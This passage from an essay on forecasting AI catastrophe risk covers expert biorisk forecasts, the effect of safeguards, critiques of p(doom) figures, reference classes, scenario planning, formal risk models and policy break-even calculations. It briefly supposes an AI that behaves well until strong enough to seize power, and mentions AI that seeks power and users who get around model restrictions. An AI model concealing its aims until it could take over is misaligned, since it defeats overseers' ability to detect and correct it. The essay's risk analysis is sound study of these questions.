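Carlsmith thinks AI could disempower humanity even if progress is gradual, if nobody finds an affordable way to make powerful systems safe. A plateau that came early enough would make his first premise false, but slower progress alone would leave every step of the argument possible.

### Biological weapons and safeguards

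Experts have estimated how much one narrower danger, a human-caused epidemic, depends on particular AI capabilities. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

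Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. To be consistent, an expert who believed the 1.5% estimate should then have raised her forecast for 2028 most of the way to 1.5%. If she concluded that the test was easier than she had thought and less informative about real weapons, she should have raised her forecast less.

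To see how such an error affects a longer forecast, suppose that the yearly risk is 0.3% before AI reaches the capability and 1.5% afterwards. The chance of at least one such epidemic from 2026 to 2035 is then 14% if AI reached the capability in 2025, but 8.7% if AI reaches it at the end of 2030. Misjudging the date by about six years therefore changes the estimated risk over the decade by about five percentage points.

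Safeguards made a larger difference. In another scenario, AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus, and the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies had to prevent users from getting around their models' restrictions and sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA had to screen customers and orders. Over a decade, these protections would lower the risk from 11.8% to 3.9%. Each year in which the capability exists without them adds about 0.85 percentage points, which is a rough estimate of the added risk when AI progresses faster than governments can respond.

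These numbers rest on judgment. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts them with estimates of cyber risk, for which experts can consult decades of recorded incidents. Sophisticated modern biological attacks have been so rare that experts must reason about events that have never happened. LEAP's global catastrophe would also kill about 8,000 times as many people as an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, so the 1.5% can't serve as an estimate of the risk of such a catastrophe.

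The study's design is still useful because it connects risk to something researchers can measure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes doing this for a whole chain of events. Experts estimate each parameter at several levels of AI capability, state how uncertain they are, and revise their answers after discussing them. A forecaster can then use any growth curve to estimate when AI will reach each level, and use the experts' estimates for the risk from then on. If a new model reaches a level earlier than expected, she can update the forecast without asking the experts again, as long as she still trusts the link between the level and the risk.

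### What to watch for

Forecasters can also say in advance which observations would change their minds most. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee named events that would substantially change their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The researchers turned these answers into 75 questions with checkable outcomes. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event did or didn't happen.

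A question about whether an event will happen is informative if the forecaster expects the answer to change her estimate, which depends on both the chance of the event and the size of the change. Suppose she puts the probability of extinction at 1%. An event with a 10% chance would raise her estimate to 5%, and its absence would lower it to about 0.6%, so learning the answer would move her estimate by 0.8 percentage points on average. Another event would raise her estimate to 50%, but she gives it only a 0.1% chance, so learning the answer would move her estimate by just 0.1 points on average.

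McCaslin and colleagues scored the superforecasters' top five questions from the interviews and the top five from a sample of popular questions on two forecasting platforms. Each score is a percentage of the most informative result possible.

| Questions from interviews | Score | Popular platform questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% | Success in aligning superintelligence | 0.28% |
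| AI systems deprive many people in a country of basic freedoms or assets | 3.55% | A computer passes a strict Turing test | 0.27% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% | Brain emulation | 0.23% |
| Developers must disable a costly AI because it seeks power | 1.59% | AI reaches parity with human intelligence | 0.14% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% | Restrictions on computing power | 0.13% |

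Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. But even the best question scored low, so no single event would come close to settling the matter for these superforecasters. There were only eight of them, they were relatively skeptical about AI risk, and they had to judge very small probabilities quickly.

The superforecasters learned most from questions about actual harm. For them, learning whether AI had caused large-scale deaths that nobody managed to stop was worth about 45 times as much as learning whether it had matched human intelligence. The experts, who were highly concerned about AI and on average put the probability of extinction at 17%, also valued questions about harm, but they cared more than the superforecasters did about whether researchers had succeeded in aligning advanced AI. Time horizons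 and benchmark scores don't directly measure harm or alignment. Yet 48% of the platforms' AI questions were about the acceleration of AI and only 7% were about harms, compared with 36% and 20% of the questions from the interviews.

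## Whether a meaningful probability can be given at all

The superforecasters who judged those questions had to start from their own probability of extinction, and some critics doubt that anyone can give a meaningful one. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that stating a probability implies expertise, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Shendruk adds that pooling the estimates only turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number". Their objection amounts to two premises and a conclusion:

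1. A probability deserves trust only if it rests on comparable past cases, or if the forecaster has had feedback on similar forecasts.
2. AI catastrophe offers neither comparable cases nor feedback.
3. The published probabilities therefore carry no information about the risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, defend the premises in detail but draw a narrower conclusion. They accept that a unique event can have a probability, and they don't mind academics or companies forecasting extinction. They object to governments relying on these forecasts, because a government that limits people's freedom must justify doing so, and a forecaster's hunch isn't enough justification. A ban on openly released AI models, for example, would harm the people who use them.

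Narayanan and Kapoor also recognize that a reliable theory can justify trusting an estimate, which the simple argument leaves out. Nobody has recorded a civilization-ending asteroid impact, but scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin agriculture. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a RAND study for the US government, Willis and colleagues (2024) expect an impact with global devastation about once in 10 million years, or a chance below 0.001% before 2100. They expect a volcanic supereruption about once in 15,000 years, or a chance of roughly 0.5% before 2100. They give no figure for AI and call the likelihood "deeply uncertain".

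The 0.5% estimate for a supereruption is close to AIRO's 0.47% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but the support for the two figures is very different. Another year of geological research will hardly change the supereruption estimate, while one alarming incident could triple the AI estimate.

### Choices that imply probabilities

Bayesians argue that people should estimate probabilities even without past cases or feedback, because they have to act in the meantime and their actions imply probabilities anyway. Suppose a $1 billion program would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $1,000 trillion by a government's estimate. Based on expected costs, rejecting the program makes sense only if the probability of the catastrophe is below 0.001%. An official who rejects it because the probability is unknowable makes the same choice as one who is confident that the probability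 is that low.

Theorems in decision theory show that anyone whose choices among gambles meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if she had a precise probability for every event. But one condition is that she can rank any two gambles. Someone may have no idea whether she would rather win a prize if AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 or if she draws a red ball from an urn with three red balls in 100. She violates the condition, but she isn't obviously irrational. Even if someone meets all the conditions, the probabilities her choices imply could be badly wrong, because the theorems require only consistency.

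Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris a more practical defense. He argues that decision-makers already rely on forecasts, but mostly on unstated ones. Participants in congressional hearings on AI assume that the risk is big enough to discuss, but they seldom say how big they think it is. If they had a shared set of estimates to refer to, they could at least explain why they are more or less worried than the experts or the superforecasters. Karger compares this to the surveys that have tracked economists' expectations of inflation since the 1960s. However, economists soon learn what inflation turned out to be. Karger also concedes that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

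People can interpret the same probability differently. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for figures about a thousand times lower. They think experts are expressing vague fears as numbers, which policymakers then interpret as vague fears again.

### Which past cases are comparable

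Forecasters often estimate an event's probability from a set of similar past cases, called a reference class, but no event has a single correct one. In 2015 no country had left the euro, but Tetlock pointed out that forecasters could compare a Greek exit to failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. For an AI catastrophe, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we cannot tell from any of these whether developers will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

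The estimate depends heavily on which cases AI is compared to. Under a rule from the mathematician Laplace, something that has never happened in n similar cases has a probability of 1/(n + 2) of happening in the next one. A forecaster who counts 200 major technologies, none of which killed a tenth of humanity, gets about 0.5% for AI. If she counts only nuclear and biological weapons, on the grounds that only they could kill so many people directly, she gets 25%. Counting a million patents would give about one in a million, but few people would accept most patented inventions as comparable to AI.

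The premise is therefore partly right, because past cases can't determine the estimate. But they make the disagreement easier to examine, because people can give reasons for treating AI as more like a weapon or more like a zipper.

### Feedback from smaller harms

Forecasters get feedback on AI benchmarks, prices and climate technology, but their accuracy on these questions has not yet shown whether those who worry about an AI catastrophe are right. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a long record could not reveal whether someone exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never states a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are evenly distributed between 0% and 100%, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster is worse under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion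 under the Brier score.

Most of this difficulty comes from the choice of questions, because the two forecasters disagree on only one question in 100. Their disagreement might barely show in the results of 100 million such questions, but 1,000 well-chosen ones can reveal which forecaster is wrong. Suppose every question is about an independent event with a true probability of 0.1%, which the exaggerating forecaster puts at 1%. Over 1,000 questions, the accurate forecaster expects one event and the exaggerating forecaster expects ten. There is a 98% chance that three or fewer happen, but if the exaggerated probability were correct, that chance would be only 1%.

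AIRO's questions about smaller harms go some way towards this, although it would be hard to find 1,000 independent ones.

Smaller AI harms might also support an extrapolation like the one for asteroids. Suppose AI causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths about once a decade. A catastrophe that kills 800 million people would kill 800,000 times as many, which is nearly six tenfold increases. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes events three times as rare, such a catastrophe happens about once in 6,500 years, but if each makes them ten times as rare, it happens once in eight million years.

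Estimating that rate of decline requires good counts of harm at several sizes. The AI Incident Database holds more than 1,600 incidents, but Shendruk notes that people submit them by hand and that the database can't have captured every incident. The extrapolation also assumes that large and small events have the same causes. This holds for asteroids, but an AI system might behave well until it was strong enough to seize power, and so cause no small disasters first. Smaller harms are therefore more informative about accidents and misuse than about a takeover.

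### Imprecise but not uninformative

An unreliable estimate can still be informative. If an estimate of 2% could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the probability could be anywhere from 0.2% to 20%. That range is very wide, but it would still rule out both one in a million and 95%.

One good reason to distrust such extreme figures is that the reasoning behind them may be flawed. If a forecaster's reasoning leads her to a risk of one in a million, but she sees a 1% chance of a flaw that would make the risk 5%, her overall estimate should be about 0.05%, which is 500 times as high. The same doubt lowers estimates near certainty. If her reasoning leads to 99.99%, but she sees a 1% chance of a flaw that would make the risk 50%, her overall estimate should be about 99.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that any forecast which allows for such flaws must be partly a guess, because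 a model can't be used to estimate the probability that it is itself wrong. That is true, but a forecaster who refuses to guess is in effect making a worse guess, that the chance of a flaw is zero.

The middle position is to give a range of probabilities. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the catastrophe happens, and assume the money could still be collected. A forecaster with a range from 0.5% to 10% would buy the ticket for up to half a cent, sell it for ten cents or more, and do neither at prices in between. She doesn't have to rank every pair of gambles, and a trader can't exploit her indecision.

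A range also fits what Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC. He called a p(doom) of 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", according to Harford. These remarks are compatible if 10% is one of many figures that the evidence permits rather than a measurement.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes separating the evidence for a catastrophe from the evidence against it. In his example, you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Only one side certainly has a star, so your Belief in rolling a star, in his technical sense, is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its Plausibility is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, you would give a probability of 1/3.

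For AI, an expert would divide 100% among evidence for a catastrophe (C), evidence against it (N) and ignorance. Belief is C, Plausibility is 100% − N, and the probability is C/(C + N). Lohn shows that the two sides of the 2023 adversarial collaboration could have started with identical Belief:

| Starting estimate | Evidence for (Belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
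| Skeptics, 0.1% | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% |
| Concerned group, 25% | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% |

On this reading, the groups would agree about the case for catastrophe but disagree about the case against it. Nobody asked them, so their actual views may have been quite different. Lohn wants policymakers to also ask experts how strong the evidence is on each side.

The answers would be no easier to check than probabilities, as Lohn acknowledges, and they can be just as unstable. The concerned group's 25% in the table is a ratio of two tiny numbers, so doubling the evidence for catastrophe to 0.1% would raise it to 40%. Combining experts' answers is also difficult. If two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe, and ignorance accounts for the rest, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, a standard rule gives 4.2%. The extra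 questions are useful mainly because they show whether an expert means ignorance or evidence against a catastrophe.

Careful thought about AI risk doesn't have to produce a number. Gowers joined the advisory panel of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute because he didn't know how worried he should be, and in October 2026 he published an attempt to reason his way to a view. He describes the debate as layers of arguments, rejoinders and further replies. In January 2025 his main argument was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. He now places his arguments from that time in the bottom layer. When he made them, he hadn't yet answered the standard rejoinders. He still calls himself "far too uncertain" to press any position on others.

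Gowers had avoided the subject partly because he feared what he might conclude. He wondered how he could face his grandson if he believed there was a 30% chance of extinction within five years and made no big effort to reduce it. The rough size of the risk affects what a person ought to do, even if he won't defend a figure.

### Planning with scenarios

Harford says forecasts can serve as small talk, attract attention or build a reputation, and he doubts that a "ritual exchange" of p(doom) figures is a good way to begin a serious conversation about regulating AI. He also worries that AI distracts people from nuclear war and pandemics, while Shendruk worries that talk of extinction distracts them from the harm AI already does. Both worries would apply even if the figures were accurate.

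Harford illustrates the alternative with a mainframe computer company whose planners had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but had not seriously considered whether customers would want that power in mainframes, laptops or game consoles. Even a perfect forecast of total demand would not have prevented the company from building the wrong machines.

Willis and colleagues chose scenario analysis, which starts with how events might unfold, because they would have had little confidence in any probability for a risk as new as AI, even one from structured interviews with experts. They trace each danger from cause to harm and look for places to intervene. For example, a government can identify ways to limit the harm from a solar storm without knowing how likely one is. It can harden the electricity grid, shut it down when a storm approaches or stockpile transformers. For AI,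 the options they list include human oversight of high-risk decisions and the ability to withdraw a faulty system. They list none for recovery after an AI catastrophe, because the possible paths and outcomes are too uncertain.

Sarma and colleagues point out that defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They recommend doing the same for AI and setting triggers for revising the plans. One such trigger is an AI that completes software projects that take several weeks on its own. By November 2026, METR's time horizons had reached about one working week, so a two-week horizon was one doubling away.

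Planners who use scenarios still need probabilities, however. Choosing which scenarios are plausible requires a rough estimate of how likely they are. Governments have no detailed plans for an alien invasion, for example, because they consider one too unlikely. A list of scenarios also isn't enough for a government to decide how to divide a limited budget among them.

### Formal risk models

Engineers faced a similar lack of past disasters when they studied nuclear power. In 1975, the US Reactor Safety Study broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to do this for AI, focusing mainly on cyberattacks and on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

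A scenario-based model estimates the risk from one kind of attack by combining how often people attempt it, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage follows. Analysts start from historical data, and experts then adjust each input for AI's abilities. An alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which every variable has a probability for each combination of its causes. Analysts can include defenses in the network and update its estimates as evidence arrives, but a standard network can't represent feedback, such as defenders responding to attackers who then change tactics.

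Most current models also treat their inputs as independent, though an AI that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others. An attack with five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, succeeds about 3% of the time if the steps are independent, but 50% of the time if a single AI capability decides all five. Modeling these dependencies takes a lot of work, because even ten inputs form 45 pairs.

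Nobody can fully validate these models without the disasters they are meant to prevent. Researchers can check parts of them, such as by measuring in trials how much AI helps novice hackers, and can test whether the results stay stable when doubtful inputs change. Jackson and colleagues warn that a model covers only the scenarios its builders thought of, so its total may be a lower bound. This makes it a poor basis for declaring an AI system safe. It can still be good enough for choosing between safeguards, because two models may give very different estimates of the expected damage but rank the safeguards in the same order.

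### Decisions at 0.5% and at 10%

For some choices, even a 20-fold disagreement about the risk makes no difference. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) raises the question of whether to invest in a pension. Suppose a worker gets 1.5 times as much value from a dollar if she saves it for retirement as she does if she spends it today. If the probability of extinction before she retires is p, saving the dollar is worth 1.5 × (1 − p) times as much as spending it. That is 1.49 at a risk of 0.5% and 1.35 at 10%, so she should save in both cases. Even a 10% risk in each of the three decades before retirement gives 1.09. She should stop saving only if the total risk exceeds one third.

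Other choices do depend on the probability. Suppose a government could delay advanced AI by five years. The delay would halve the risk of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people, but it would also postpone medical advances that would have saved ten million lives. If the risk without the delay is 0.5%, the delay saves two million lives in expectation, fewer than the ten million lost. If the risk is 10%, it saves 40 million. The expected lives saved equal the lives lost at a risk of 2.5%.

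The size of the catastrophe matters as much as its probability. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people, the break-even probability would fall to 0.25%, so the delay would be worthwhile at both 0.5% and 10%. Counting everyone who might ever be born would lower that threshold almost to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward outweighs any doubt about whether God exists.

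Decision-makers also have to estimate the effect of a policy. Sarma and colleagues observe that knowing an event has a 20% chance is little help in judging whether a given action would change that chance. In this example, the delay would not be worthwhile even at a 10% risk if it removed only a tenth of that risk.

A government that can't narrow its range can look for measures that help throughout it. Suppose a testing requirement would remove a tenth of the risk and cost 200,000 lives through a short delay:

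| Measure | Expected lives saved, minus cost, at 0.5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year delay | −8 million | +30 million |
| Testing requirement | +0.2 million | +7.8 million |

Testing is worthwhile at both ends of the range, but it would fail the stricter standard of Narayanan and Kapoor, who want policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay replied that policies should also be good enough if the risk is high, and asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident, given so much uncertainty, that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom, which is a political judgment rather than one about probability.

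If the risk is 10%, a government that chose only the testing would save 22 million fewer lives in expectation than if it chose the longer delay. The government could start with testing and prepare the delay in case a trigger is met, but this works only if the warning comes early enough to act on.
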